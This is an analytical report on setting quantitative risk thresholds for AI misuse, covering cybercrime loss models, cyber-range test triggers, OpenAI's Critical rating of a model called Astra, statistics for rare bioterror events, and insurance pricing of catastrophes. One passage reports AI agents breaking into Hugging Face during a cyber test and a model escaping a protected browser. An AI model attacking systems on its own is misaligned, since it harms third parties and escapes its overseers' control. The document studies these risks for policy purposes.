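Only two of the inputs, the $500 billion total and the 60% success rate against large firms, have outside evidence behind them. The 60% is how often Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network in tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The network was small and undefended, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, so real firms should be harder to attack. Anterola and colleagues also tried multiplying success rates for the separate steps of an attack, which gave 8.4%. Using that figure instead of 60% would cut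 the added harm to large firms from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion.

They acknowledge choosing everything else themselves. They picked the attempts, success rates and costs to make the rows add up to $500 billion, so the 73% share reflects those choices and isn't a finding about crime. The $500 billion also includes the $100 billion spent on prevention, which the table treats as damage from successful attacks.

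Applying the higher success rate only to the extra attempts makes the result too low, because it leaves out any gain from AI to criminals already at work. If all 96 million phishing attempts succeeded 12% of the time, phishing alone would add $35.2 billion instead of $19.2 billion.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, handled the uncertainty more carefully. They modelled nine kinds of attack and split the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes. For ransomware against smaller firms, nine cybersecurity experts estimated how each factor would change as AI systems solved harder test problems. For the other kinds of attack, the researchers used language models instead of experts to produce the estimates. They then used Monte Carlo simulation, drawing values at random from the estimated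 ranges thousands of times, to produce a range of possible losses.

In the simulations, the AI systems of the time raised the risk for seven of the nine kinds of attack. The experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chance of success. This makes setting a threshold harder, because tests of an AI system mostly bear on the chance of success. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures yet.

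*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) points out an advantage of cyber estimates, which is that analysts will know a risk model needs revising if it predicts ten times as much damage and losses barely change. But $67.9 billion is only 14% of $500 billion, so a prediction of that size could be badly wrong without anyone noticing.

### Who can use the system

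Anterola and colleagues next multiplied the added harm by a factor for how easily attackers could use the system. They set the factor at 1 for public access and raised it to 2 for open weights, because anyone can download these files and alter them to remove the safeguards.

| Who has access | Factor | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with open weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| The public | 1 | $67.9 billion |
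| The public, with safety filters | 0.45–0.6 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers | 0.001–0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| The company's own staff | Almost 0 | Less than $0.01 billion |

For vetted customers, the factor is lowest for petty criminals, who would rarely pass an identity check, and highest for governments, which can pose as legitimate buyers. All the factors are assumptions.

To keep added harm below $1 billion a year, safeguards would have to cut attackers' access to about 1.5% of what public release gives them. Anterola and colleagues take the $1 billion from the California and New York laws, although those laws apply it to single incidents rather than yearly totals. Their firmest conclusion is that public access would exceed this limit even if cybercrime cost only $100 billion a year, because it would still add $13.6 billion in harm.

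That conclusion depends more on the limit than on the risk model. When losses start at hundreds of billions of dollars, almost any noticeable effect of AI will exceed $1 billion. Under a limit of $100 billion a year, public access would pass and only open weights would fail. Even with good loss data, a regulator still has to choose between those limits.

Restricting one company's system may also only delay the harm. In 2025, open-weight models trailed the best systems by 6 to 10 months on cyber tests. AISI has since measured smaller gaps, but it did so before the latest jump in capabilities.

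### Defensive uses of AI

The $67.9 billion figure excludes AI's benefits to defenders, who use it to patch flaws, filter fraudulent messages and spot intruders. This omission matters most for common fraud and malware, where Anterola and colleagues think defensive AI is most mature and their estimate of added harm is largest.

They tested the effect of this omission by reducing the added harm from the first four rows. A 25% reduction lowers the headline estimate to $55.5 billion, a 50% reduction to $43.1 billion, and a 75% reduction to $30.7 billion. Even if defenders prevented all of the added harm in those rows, $18.25 billion would remain, mostly from attacks on large firms.

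But the test is too narrow. It includes only defensive AI's ability to cancel the harm that AI adds, although defensive AI could also stop attacks that would have happened anyway. Preventing 14% of the $500 billion in existing harm would offset the entire $67.9 billion. Lukosiute and colleagues accept that AI's net effect on cybercrime could be good, but they expect the benefits to be uneven because large companies and rich countries buy most of the world's security. Small firms and hospitals could suffer more attacks even if total losses fell.

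Defensive benefits are a better argument for releasing a system to defenders than for releasing it to everyone. A company that starts with vetted security teams keeps part of the benefit and shuts out most criminals.

### Test results as a trigger

A company can't rerun a disputed calculation every time it finishes a model, so it needs a trigger it can test for. Anterola and colleagues propose requiring stronger safeguards for any AI system that can complete a cyber range, a simulated network on which the system attempts a whole attack. They chose AISI's The Last Ones, which has 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first system to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

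OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the same month and reported 2 completions in 10 attempts. It rated the system "High", a level for systems that remove bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks, and released it with additional safeguards. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold. Anthropic had written in an earlier version that the right threshold was unclear, and it dropped the category in the February 2026 version. Mythos Preview did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on the range, but no written cyber threshold required Anthropic to take precautions, though it could still choose to.

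Google's policy has a different kind of cyber threshold, which applies when a system helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". This is closer to a risk threshold, but showing that a system has crossed it requires a risk model to estimate harm from test results.

Anterola and colleagues compare 6 completions for Mythos Preview with 2 for GPT-5.5, which exaggerates the difference. The 6 comes from a later round, in which AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had 3 completions. With ten attempts each, the 95% intervals for that round run from 26% to 88% for Mythos Preview and from 7% to 65% for GPT-5.5. They overlap too much to tell from the range alone which system is better.

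The proposed trigger would have flagged both systems, and outsiders can easily check it. But it would have come late for OpenAI, which had treated a model as High since February, before any system had completed the range.

The rule also has a statistical flaw. To guard against a single lucky run, Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero. With the formula they chose, that happens after one completion, so the requirement adds no protection. How easily a system triggers the rule then depends on the number of attempts. A system that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of triggering it in 10 attempts and a 92% chance in 50. Whoever adopts the rule has to specify the number of attempts and the amount of computation allowed, since systems get further when they can work for longer.

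### OpenAI's Critical finding

OpenAI uses judgement, not a single test result, to decide whether a system has reached its highest level, Critical. A system reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra was Critical, and on 1 September it concluded that Astra was Critical.

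OpenAI based the finding on benchmarks and on expert-led tests in which Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system. OpenAI gave no cyber-range score. Astra scored 100% on one public benchmark, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Irregular, an outside company, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

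Using judgement allowed OpenAI to replace a test that was no longer informative. A trigger at the first completed range would not have helped here, because GPT-5.5 had already crossed it. But outsiders couldn't have known beforehand which results would lead OpenAI to rate Astra Critical, and a company under commercial pressure could use the same freedom to explain away a bad result. In this case OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and limited access to its advanced cyber abilities, at first to a small group of testers.

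OpenAI then decided that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. In its tests of attempts to bypass them, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Under Anterola and colleagues' $1 billion limit, safeguards would have to remove about 98.5% of attackers' access. The two percentages aren't directly comparable because OpenAI also monitors use and restricts accounts. Its announcement gives no figure for all the protections combined.

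The Critical finding also covers the danger that Astra could attack systems on its own, which OpenAI's safeguards have to prevent. Concern about this grew after the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a cyber test. The $67.9 billion leaves out this danger because Anterola and colleagues count only attacks that people choose to make.

### Attacks missing from the record

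Everyday cyber losses are common enough to count, but cyberattacks that kill thousands of people are almost as absent from the record as biological attacks on that scale. Lukosiute and colleagues estimate that WannaCry, a 2017 malware outbreak, cost at most about $10 billion. According to a July 2026 study listed in GovAI's *Threat Modeling*, a catastrophic attack on the US power grid would have to black out around 100 million people for roughly a week, about 10,000 times as much disruption as any recorded cyberattack on a grid.

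Anterola and colleagues had to estimate the frequency and harm of such attacks anyway. For the most serious kind, "strategic national-scale compromise", they assumed 12 attempts a year without AI, a 10% chance of success and $10 billion in harm per success. That implies an average of 1.2 successes a year, each as costly as the highest estimate for WannaCry. The record contains far fewer attacks of that size.

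The assumed effect of AI is 0.24 more attempts a year, each with a 0.1% chance of success, or about one extra successful attack every 4,200 years. At $10 million per life, a $10 billion attack is as bad as 1,000 deaths. The UK transport rule allows a loss of that size at most once in 10,000 years, so even this low guess is over the limit. If the success rate were 10%, there would be an extra successful attack about every 42 years, yet the headline estimate would rise only from $67.9 billion to $68.1 billion.

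A hundredfold increase in the chance of the worst attacks would therefore add little to total expected losses, so a developer that limits those losses also needs a separate limit for catastrophic cyberattacks. The million complaints a year provide almost no evidence of how likely such attacks are. Anterola and colleagues found the evidence on biological attacks too thin to propose a numerical threshold.

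## What statistics can draw from a nearly empty record

The FBI receives about a million cybercrime complaints a year, but researchers have found only a few dozen biological attacks by terrorists in half a century of records. Hardly any of those attacks killed anyone. A developer who needs a yearly probability for an attack that kills thousands has to estimate it from this record, from records of other events, or from judgement.

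### The attacks on record

Three cases dominate the record. In 1984, members of a religious commune in Oregon contaminated restaurant food with salmonella, making 751 people ill but killing nobody. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried several times in the early 1990s to spread biological agents but failed each time. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States.

*Bioterrorism*, a study of the Global Terrorism Database, lists 33 biological attacks between 1970 and 2019, with 9 deaths and 806 injuries. The Oregon poisonings account for most of the injuries and the anthrax letters for more than half of the deaths.

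No terrorist has ever started an epidemic, but Japan's government did when it attacked Chinese towns with biological weapons around the Second World War. One of the attacks caused an outbreak that killed an estimated 30,000 people (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, 2017). Anyone setting a threshold for misuse has to count this outbreak if the threshold covers governments, but can leave it out if the threshold covers only individuals and small groups.

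Counts of smaller attacks vary between sources. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Going Viral* finds 38 in the same database over the same years, not 33. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite a review that lists 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014. Many were hoaxes or threats, and only one killed anyone. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons* uses a broader database and finds 123 events involving biological agents between 1990 and 2020, or about four a year, which is six times the rate in *Bioterrorism*.

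JASON's *Rare Events* (2009), a report by scientists who advise the US government, suggests that even the anthrax letters might not count as terrorism because the culprit was a government employee and not a member of a terrorist group. It also gives the death toll as seven instead of five.

These disagreements matter when setting a limit on biological attacks of any size. But if the limit covers only attacks that kill at least 1,000 people, the number of attacks by terrorists is zero under every definition.

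### Bounds and averages from zero events

Suppose a deliberate epidemic had the same chance of occurring in each of the 50 years from 1970 to 2019, independent of the other years. If that chance was 6%, the probability of 50 years without one was 0.94^50, or about 5%. A higher chance would make such a record even less likely, so statisticians call 6% the 95% upper bound.

The general formula is the rule of three: after n trials without an event, the 95% upper bound on its probability per trial is about 3/n. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had performed an operation more than 30 times without a disaster.

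The 6% is an upper limit, not an estimate of the rate. Lower rates fit the record better, and a rate of zero fits it best. To get an average of the possible rates from an empty record, an analyst has to add a prior, which states how likely each rate seemed before the analyst saw the data.

Laplace's rule starts by treating every yearly probability from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After n empty years, it gives a probability of 1/(n + 2) for the next year, so 50 empty years give 1 in 52, or 1.9%. Another common choice, the Jeffreys prior, is designed to build in as little opinion as possible. If attacks arrive at random at a constant average rate (a Poisson process), this prior has the same effect as having seen half an event before the count began. The average estimate of the yearly rate is then 0.5/50, or 1%.

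An analyst can also start with a real opinion. In the last two rows of the table, the analyst expresses that opinion as if they had already seen half an event in a longer period.

| Starting point | Average yearly chance before the data | Average after 50 empty years | 95% chance that the rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every probability equally likely (Laplace) | 50% | 1.9% | 5.7% |
| Jeffreys prior | Undefined | 1.0% | 3.8% |
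| Half an event in 333 years | 0.15% | 0.13% | 0.5% |
| Half an event in 5,000 years | 0.01% | 0.0099% | 0.04% |

The four analysts' answers range from 0.0099% to 1.9%, a factor of nearly 200, although all four used the same 50 years of data. The data barely changed the estimates of the two who started with an opinion.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue that priors meant to be neutral are a poor choice when the count is zero. Different neutral priors give different estimates, and some assume absurd rates. Laplace's rule, for example, starts from an average of one epidemic caused by terrorists every two years.

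They prefer a prior based on existing knowledge. In their example, a new drug for X-ray imaging has caused no serious reaction in 167 patients, and an older drug causes one in 0.15% of patients. The rule of three puts the new drug's risk at up to 1.8%, twelve times the older drug's. A prior centred on the older drug lowers that upper limit to 0.11%. This is sensible for drugs because the older one has a long record. Deliberate epidemics have no older version with a known rate, so the prior has to come from judgement or from events that somebody thinks are similar.

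Using the 6% as a cautious estimate can backfire, as Winkler and colleagues show. Smith's newborn daughter was the first of about 13,000 babies to test positive for certain rare disorders. The rule of three gave a high estimate of the test's false-positive rate, which lowered her estimated chance of being ill to 1.8%. Using the average rate from a prior based on expert advice gave 5.3%.

The same thing can happen with an AI threshold. A limit on the relative increase in risk becomes looser as the assumed baseline rises. If the existing yearly risk is 6%, a 10% limit would let a developer add 0.6 percentage points, which is 60 times the illustrative limit of 1 in 10,000 discussed earlier.

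Multiplying cautious figures also compounds their overestimates, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns. Suppose an attack has three steps, each with a best guess of 10% and an upper bound of 30%. The best guesses multiply to 0.1% and the upper bounds to 2.7%. A decision about expected harm should use the average, with any safety margin added separately so that people can see it.

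### How little waiting teaches

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, puts the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker at 0.15% without capable AI assistance and about 1% with it. Expected harm is nearly seven times as high at the higher rate, so it would be useful to know which rate applies.

But a quiet decade would barely help distinguish the two rates, as the earlier comparison of cyber and biological records showed. The probability of ten quiet years is 98.5% at the lower rate and 90.4% at the higher one, a likelihood ratio of 1.09. It would take about 270 quiet years to reach a ratio of 10.

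By the rule of three, it would take 2,000 years without an event to show that the annual rate is below 0.15%. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 years, several times as long as writing has existed.

The record would become informative only after an attack, which is the harm the threshold is meant to prevent. One epidemic within ten years is over six times as likely at the higher rate. With the Jeffreys prior, one event in the 51st year would raise the estimate from 1% to about 2.9%.

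These calculations assume a constant rate, which AI may have changed. About four years have passed since ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022. Four trials are too few for the rule of three, but the exact calculation gives an upper bound of 53% a year. Earlier years help only if they resemble the present, which is what a developer is trying to find out. At best, the 50 years describe the risk without AI. A limit on added risk requires an estimate of how much risk AI adds, and those years contain no information about that.

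### Extrapolating from other terrorist attacks

Ordinary terrorism has a much larger record. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) used data on 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007 to estimate how likely an attack as large as the one on New York on September 11 was. They first removed that attack, which killed 2,749 people by their count, from the data. The largest remaining attack killed about 500.

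Deaths from terrorism follow a heavy-tailed distribution. Most attacks kill few people, but huge ones are far more common than a bell curve would predict. Among attacks with at least 10 deaths, the share with at least x deaths is roughly (x/10) to the power −1.4, so an attack ten times as deadly is about 25 times as rare. At 2,749 deaths, the toll of the September 11 attack in New York, the share is about 1 in 2,600. The data contain 994 attacks with at least 10 deaths, so the expected number at least as deadly as New York's is 0.38, and the chance of at least one is 32%.

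That figure comes from a curve called a power law. Two other curves fit the data about as well, but their probabilities drop faster for the largest events. Clauset and Woodard fitted all three to thousands of random resamplings of the data, and their estimates ranged from 11% to 35%, depending on the curve. In a second database, the power law gave 53%.

When they fitted each type of weapon separately, they estimated a 2.3% chance that chemical and biological attacks would produce an event that size over the 40 years, or about 0.06% a year. The 90% interval for the 40-year figure ran from 0 to 8.5%.

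Millett and Snyder-Beattie made a similar calculation, which they called naive, to estimate the risk of human extinction. They assumed that one biological attack occurs each year and that the share of attacks killing at least x people is x to the power −0.5. Their formula gives a 1.9% annual chance of an attack that kills at least 2,749 people, about thirty times the figure from Clauset and Woodard. For at least 10,000 deaths, it gives 1%.

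The formula also assumes that each of those yearly attacks kills somebody. In the cited review, only one incident in 42 did. Counting only deadly attacks, at one every 42 years, lowers the estimate from 1% to about 0.02%, a factor of 42, without any change to the curve.

Forecasts depend just as much on the number of attacks. Clauset and Woodard estimated a 4–12% chance of another attack on that scale in 2012–2021 if there were 400 deadly attacks a year, 19–46% if there were 2,000, and 64–94% if there were 10,000.

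A bigger problem for biological risk is that extrapolation assumes large attacks come from the same process as small ones. JASON points out that no terrorist has used a nuclear weapon, so the curve doesn't account for them and may badly understate the chance of an enormous attack. The same objection applies to epidemics. A bomb kills people nearby, whereas an epidemic's death toll depends on how far the disease spreads from person to person. Thousands of bombings and a few dozen poisonings and hoaxes are poor evidence about that spread. If AI made it easier to start an epidemic, the fitted curve wouldn't change until somebody succeeded.

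History can also mislead when the process changes for other reasons. *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014) gives the example of a forecaster in 1864. Nobody had yet killed a US president in office, so a forecast based on history alone would have been that nobody would in the next 40 years, but assassins killed three in that time. The rule of three, applied to the 75 years since the first president took office, gives an upper bound of 4% a year, which is better than a forecast of zero but still well below the actual rate of 7.5% over the next 40 years.

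The same comment cites research showing that terrorist attacks come in clusters, because one attack makes others more likely for a while. Fifty years without an attack therefore provide less evidence than 50 independent trials would, so all the bounds above are too tight.

### Choosing a reference class

Engineers often have to estimate failure rates for parts that have never failed. Atwood and Vaurio (2014), in *Zero failure data*, note that borrowing failure rates from similar equipment often gives better estimates than a neutral prior. Engineers can usually tell which pumps resemble a new one, but it is much less clear which crimes resemble an attempt to start an epidemic closely enough to borrow their rates.

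Righetti compared several candidates, expressed as attempts per million people per year. The last column shows what each would mean if a million people were able to make an attempt.

| Reference class | Attempts per million people per year | One attempt every |
|---|---|---|
| Past plots whose authors might have chosen an epidemic | About 0.01 | 100 years |
| Publicly known attempts to kill US presidents | About 0.1 | 10 years |
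| People with certain extreme beliefs, times the share who act violently on such beliefs | 0.00002 to 0.01 | 100 to 50,000 years |

Righetti treats the last row as a lower bound, but the classes still differ by a factor of up to 5,000, and each depends on a good deal of judgement. For the first, someone has to decide from the case files who would have tried to cause an epidemic if they could. For the second, Righetti thinks that epidemic terrorism is more than ten times rarer than attempts on presidents but that databases miss many attempts, and he treats the two corrections as roughly cancelling out.

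Counting attempts missing from the public record could greatly raise the estimated rate. The record shows about eight US incidents involving the poison ricin this century, or roughly 0.3 a year. Some experts told Righetti that the true number of people who intend to use it is above 10 a year, more than thirty times as many. Police may know about plots that they never publicise, and nobody knows about the ones that people abandon.

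Success rates also vary widely between reference classes. Of 32 plots against US presidents since the Second World War, two (6%) injured the target. Of 23 elaborate heists Righetti considered, 18 (78%) succeeded. Anyone can defend a high or a low estimate by picking a suitable reference class, so a developer should publish the classes it rejected along with the one it used.

A reference class can also go out of date quickly. Chemical attacks are probably the closest comparison for biological ones, and *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021* found 353 of them, with 44 deaths. There were 32 attacks in 2016 and three to five a year by 2020–2021. An analyst who used the 2016 figure would have overestimated the annual number by a factor of at least six within five years.

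Better records wouldn't account for how AI could change people's choice of weapons. People in past cases chose weapons with their own abilities in mind. Righetti notes that someone who expects a year of work and a 1% chance of success is less likely to try than someone who expects three months and a 20% chance. If AI makes biological weapons easier to build, people who would once have used a gun or a bomb may switch. The old rate of attempts would then underestimate future attempts, even if the number of violent people stayed the same.

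### Counting near misses

The forecaster of 1864 did have one warning. In 1835 a man pointed two pistols at President Andrew Jackson, and both misfired. Counting precursors, rather than only murdered presidents, would include that attempt.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has analysed accident precursors since 1979. When something goes wrong at a power plant, engineers work out the probability that it would have led to core damage, given the safeguards that were still working. They can add up these probabilities to estimate the accident rate without waiting for an accident. Ten incidents in 1,000 reactor-years, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of damaging the core, come to 0.01 expected accidents, or 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year.

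Suppose terrorists made 20 serious attempts to start an epidemic in 50 years, and all of them failed. Those failures show only that each attempt's chance of success was probably below 14%. The yearly risk was 0.4% if that chance was 1 in 100, but 0.004% if it was 1 in 10,000. Nuclear engineers can choose between such figures because they know how the plant works and can test its pumps and valves, but nobody has that kind of knowledge about attackers.

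Even a well-known case like Aum Shinrikyo is hard to score. JASON says the cult's 1993 anthrax attack failed because of a single mistake. That would make it a very near miss for a mass poisoning, but not for an epidemic, because anthrax doesn't normally spread between people. Two years later the cult killed 12 people on the Tokyo subway with sarin, a chemical weapon. No one knows whether the 1993 failure made a later biological attack more or less likely.

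JASON suggests collecting more data on what it calls the middle ground, such as hoaxes, statements of intent and attempts to buy restricted materials, and checking whether these correlate with real attacks. The idea comes from workplace safety, where small accidents and fatal ones often have the same causes, so preventing the small ones helps prevent the fatal ones. It may not carry over to attacks, because a person who posts harmless powder to a newspaper may have little in common with a group trying to cause an epidemic. JASON also warns that groups may hide their work or exaggerate it, as Iraq had reason to do under Saddam Hussein.

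Some precursors are at least common enough to count. Righetti cites a database of 581 attempts by terrorists to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, of which 263 succeeded. Among individuals seeking biological agents, 10 of 48 succeeded, or 21%, with a sampling uncertainty range of about 10% to 35%. The figure is probably too high, because successes are easier to find out about than failures. It also covers only one part of the problem, since obtaining an agent is far from causing an epidemic.

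Counting precursors also makes it possible to detect change sooner. Suppose there are normally two serious attempts a year and AI doubles that to four. After five years, a count of 20 would be about 48 times as likely at the new rate as at the old one. Ten years of waiting for an epidemic gave a ratio of only 1.09. Misuse cases that AI companies find among their own users could go into the same count.

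Counting attempts only works if police and companies keep looking equally hard. A scare about AI could double the number of reported attempts with no change in the real number. The count could also fall as the danger rose, if AI let attackers finish sooner and gave police less time to notice them. And a higher count doesn't show whether each attempt has become more likely to succeed, the change that worries AI developers most.

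### The case against estimating at all

The US Department of Defense asked JASON whether scientific models could anticipate terrorist attacks with weapons of mass destruction, and JASON answered that no credible method existed. It argued that nobody can test a model of an event that has never happened, and that "unvalidated models cannot be relied upon". People are also harder to model than physical systems, and terrorists change their plans in response to defences. JASON worried that officials would rush models into use and neglect the slower work of gathering data.

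At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (2022), Orlitsky argued that prediction is impossible for a one-off event such as a nuclear incident, which either happens or doesn't, citing two prominent thinkers who disagreed about whether such an event even has a probability.

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, think some of AI's harms are missing from every calculation because nobody has thought of them yet. They use "the Lucretius problem" to mean the habit of judging future risks only by past ones. They still favor numerical estimates, and propose that one team write detailed disaster scenarios and that insurance underwriters then estimate the probability and cost of each.

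Much of JASON's criticism concerns predictions of particular attacks, including who will carry them out and when. A risk threshold requires only a long-run probability, which JASON is more open to estimating. Seismologists can't predict a particular earthquake, but they use the frequency of small ones to help estimate the risk of large ones, and engineers design buildings accordingly. JASON itself estimated a 7% chance of another terrorist attack on the scale of New York's within ten years.

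The comparison with earthquakes has limits, as JASON acknowledges. Seismologists also have fault maps and some understanding of the physics, and nothing similar exists for terrorists. So JASON is right that no one can validate a figure such as 0.15% for a deliberate epidemic, and a developer shouldn't present one as a measurement. But a developer who says the risk is negligible is also giving an estimate that no one can validate.

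Even an empty record is evidence against high estimates of risk. If the yearly chance had been 10%, the probability of 50 years without an event would have been about 0.5%, so anyone who believes the risk before AI was that high needs a very good explanation. At 1% the probability is 61%, and at 0.01% it is 99.5%. The record is compatible with both rates, although one is 100 times the other. To help choose between them, JASON advises working on smaller parts of the problem that people can test, such as how often attackers obtain an agent and how much an AI system helps a novice in a laboratory.

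## How insurers price losses that have not happened

Insurers often sell cover against disasters that have never happened. To set a price, they need to estimate how often the disaster will occur and how much it will cost. An AI developer setting a risk threshold for biological attacks needs similar estimates. Some of the insurers' methods can help, but their prices are a poor guide to how likely a catastrophe is.

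### Frequency, size and the exceedance curve

The standard starting point is a compound Poisson process. Events arrive at random at an average rate of λ per year, and each causes a loss drawn at random from the same set of possible sizes. The year's total is the sum of those losses. If the events are independent of one another, and their sizes don't depend on how many there are, two formulas follow:

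- Average yearly loss = λ × average loss per event
- Variance of the yearly loss = λ × average of the squared loss per event

Suppose an insurer covers a kind of cyberattack that happens once every 20 years on average, so λ is 0.05. The figures are invented.

| Loss per attack | Share of attacks | Yearly chance of a loss at least this large |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 80% | About 1 in 20 |
| $500 million | 16% | About 1 in 100 |
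| $2 billion | 4% | About 1 in 500 |

The average attack costs $240 million, so the average yearly loss is $12 million. The standard deviation is $102 million. The insurer pays nothing in 95 years out of 100 and far more than $12 million in the other five.

Plotting the last column against the first gives an exceedance curve, a graph of the yearly probability that losses will exceed each size. Safety regulators use the same kind of graph for societal risk, with deaths in place of dollars. The area under the curve is the average yearly loss. Here the first $100 million of loss has a 5% chance of being paid, the next $400 million a 1% chance and the last $1.5 billion a 0.2% chance, which adds $5 million, $4 million and $3 million to the average, for a total of $12 million.

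Insurers draw such curves for attacks that nobody has carried out. The U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) gives results for three imagined cyberattacks, each applied to a different group of US insurers:

| Imagined attack | Yearly cyber premiums | Average yearly loss | 1-in-20-year loss | 1-in-1,000-year loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware attack through an email provider | $338 million | $20.5 million | $51.6 million | Over $1.7 billion |
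| Mass cancellation of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity | $2.66 billion | $117.8 million | None | $13.9 billion |
| Ransomware that spreads by itself through a flaw in an operating system | $4.17 billion | $238.9 million | None | $49.2 billion |

The average loss from the self-spreading ransomware is only 6% of the insurers' premiums, but the 1-in-1,000-year loss would equal nearly 12 years of premiums. Treasury staff ran 10,000 simulations, so the 1-in-1,000-year estimate depends on roughly the ten worst results. Running more simulations would make the estimate more stable, but wouldn't correct any error in the attack frequency that the modelling tool assumes.

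### From expected loss to premium

An insurer that charged only the $12 million average would go bankrupt in the first bad year unless it had other money to draw on. The EU's Solvency II rules require insurers to hold enough capital to cover their losses in 99.5% of years, or all but the worst 1 in 200. If the insurer in the example has no other business, it must be able to cover a loss of $500 million. Investors who put up that capital could lose it, so they might want a return 8 percentage points a year higher than a safe investment pays.

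The insurer also doubts its own frequency estimate, so it charges as if attacks were 50% more common. Leaving out running costs, the premium is:

| Part of the premium | Yearly amount |
|---|---|
| Expected loss | $12 million |
| Charge for uncertainty | $6 million |
| Cost of capital (8% of $500 million) | $40 million |
| Total | $58 million |

Only about a fifth of the premium is expected loss. An outsider who knew that an average attack costs $240 million and treated the whole premium as expected loss would conclude that attacks happen about every four years, whereas the insurer estimates one every 20 years. An insurer with many unrelated risks needs less capital for each and can charge less, even if its estimate of the probability is the same.

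Under the capital rule, the required capital also doesn't depend on how bad the worst 0.5% of years could be. If the rarest attack in the example cost $200 billion instead of $2 billion, the average yearly loss would rise from $12 million to $408 million, but the 1-in-200-year loss would still be $500 million. A deliberate epidemic with a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000, the illustrative limit used earlier, would not affect the required capital if it were the only such risk, however many people it killed.

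### How insurers handle terrorism

Before September 2001, many US policies covered terrorism without pricing it separately. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, insurers generally stopped covering it after the attacks because they thought the risk too high for the premiums they charged. A U.S. House of Representatives (2026) committee report adds that they lacked the data to model or price it. Congress responded in 2002 with a federal backstop, under which the government shares the largest losses. The Congressional Research Service (2026) describes it as a temporary measure, due to expire in 2005, that would give insurers time to gather data and build capacity.

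Congress has since renewed the backstop four times. Insurers now have terrorism models, but after more than twenty years they still lack the data they need. The Treasury reports that attacks are too infrequent for anyone to easily model their frequency or severity. A trade group for reinsurers, which insure insurers, told the Treasury that the models had undergone no transformational change in recent years.

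Under the 2025 terms, the government pays nothing until insured losses from terrorism reach $200 million in a year. Each insurer then bears losses up to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the covered kinds of insurance, and the government pays 80% of the rest. An insurer with $1 billion in premiums and $700 million in losses would pay $300 million, and the government would pay $400 million. The programme does not cover total losses above $100 billion a year.

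Insurers also limit how much they cover in one place, since a single attack on a city centre could bring claims from thousands of customers. Many exclude nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks, which the law allows if the policy excludes those hazards whatever their cause. One modelling firm estimated that such attacks could cause losses of up to $625 billion, over six times the programme's cap. Workers' compensation is the main exception to these exclusions, because state laws require it to cover all injuries at work. Some insurers offer wider cover, and the broker Marsh expects more to follow.

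Premiums show which places insurers consider most exposed. Where insurers charged for terrorism risk in 2025, the charge made up 19% of workers' compensation premiums in Washington, DC, and 0.3% in Vermont. But a threshold needs an absolute probability, and these charges also depend on how many workers are in one place and how much help insurers expect from the government. North Dakota, Ohio and Washington state, where a state body provides all workers' compensation, have no separate terrorism charge, though the risk there is not zero.

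### Estimating losses from a bomb in Atlanta

Each year the Treasury sends insurers a "modeled loss scenario" (Federal Register, 2026), an imagined attack for which they must estimate their losses. The 2024 exercise described a car bomb that spreads radioactive material through Atlanta. The text, which Carpenter and colleagues reproduce, specifies the street corner, the time, the wind and the neighbourhoods affected. Insurers had to estimate property damage, lost business and workers' compensation claims, and then work out how much they, their reinsurers and the government would each pay.

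According to the U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2024), insurers' loss estimates came to about $10.1 billion, of which the government would pay $4.5 billion. Loss estimates for the 2026 exercise, a combined physical and cyber attack on data centres in Ashburn, Virginia, came to $14.6 billion, including $12.9 billion from cyber insurance.

The exercise estimates what an attack would cost and who would pay, but not how likely it is. If the Atlanta attack has a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000, the average yearly loss is about $10 million. At 1 in 100,000, it is about $100,000. The Treasury can learn whether the backstop would be sufficient without choosing between those figures, but somebody setting a risk threshold has to choose.

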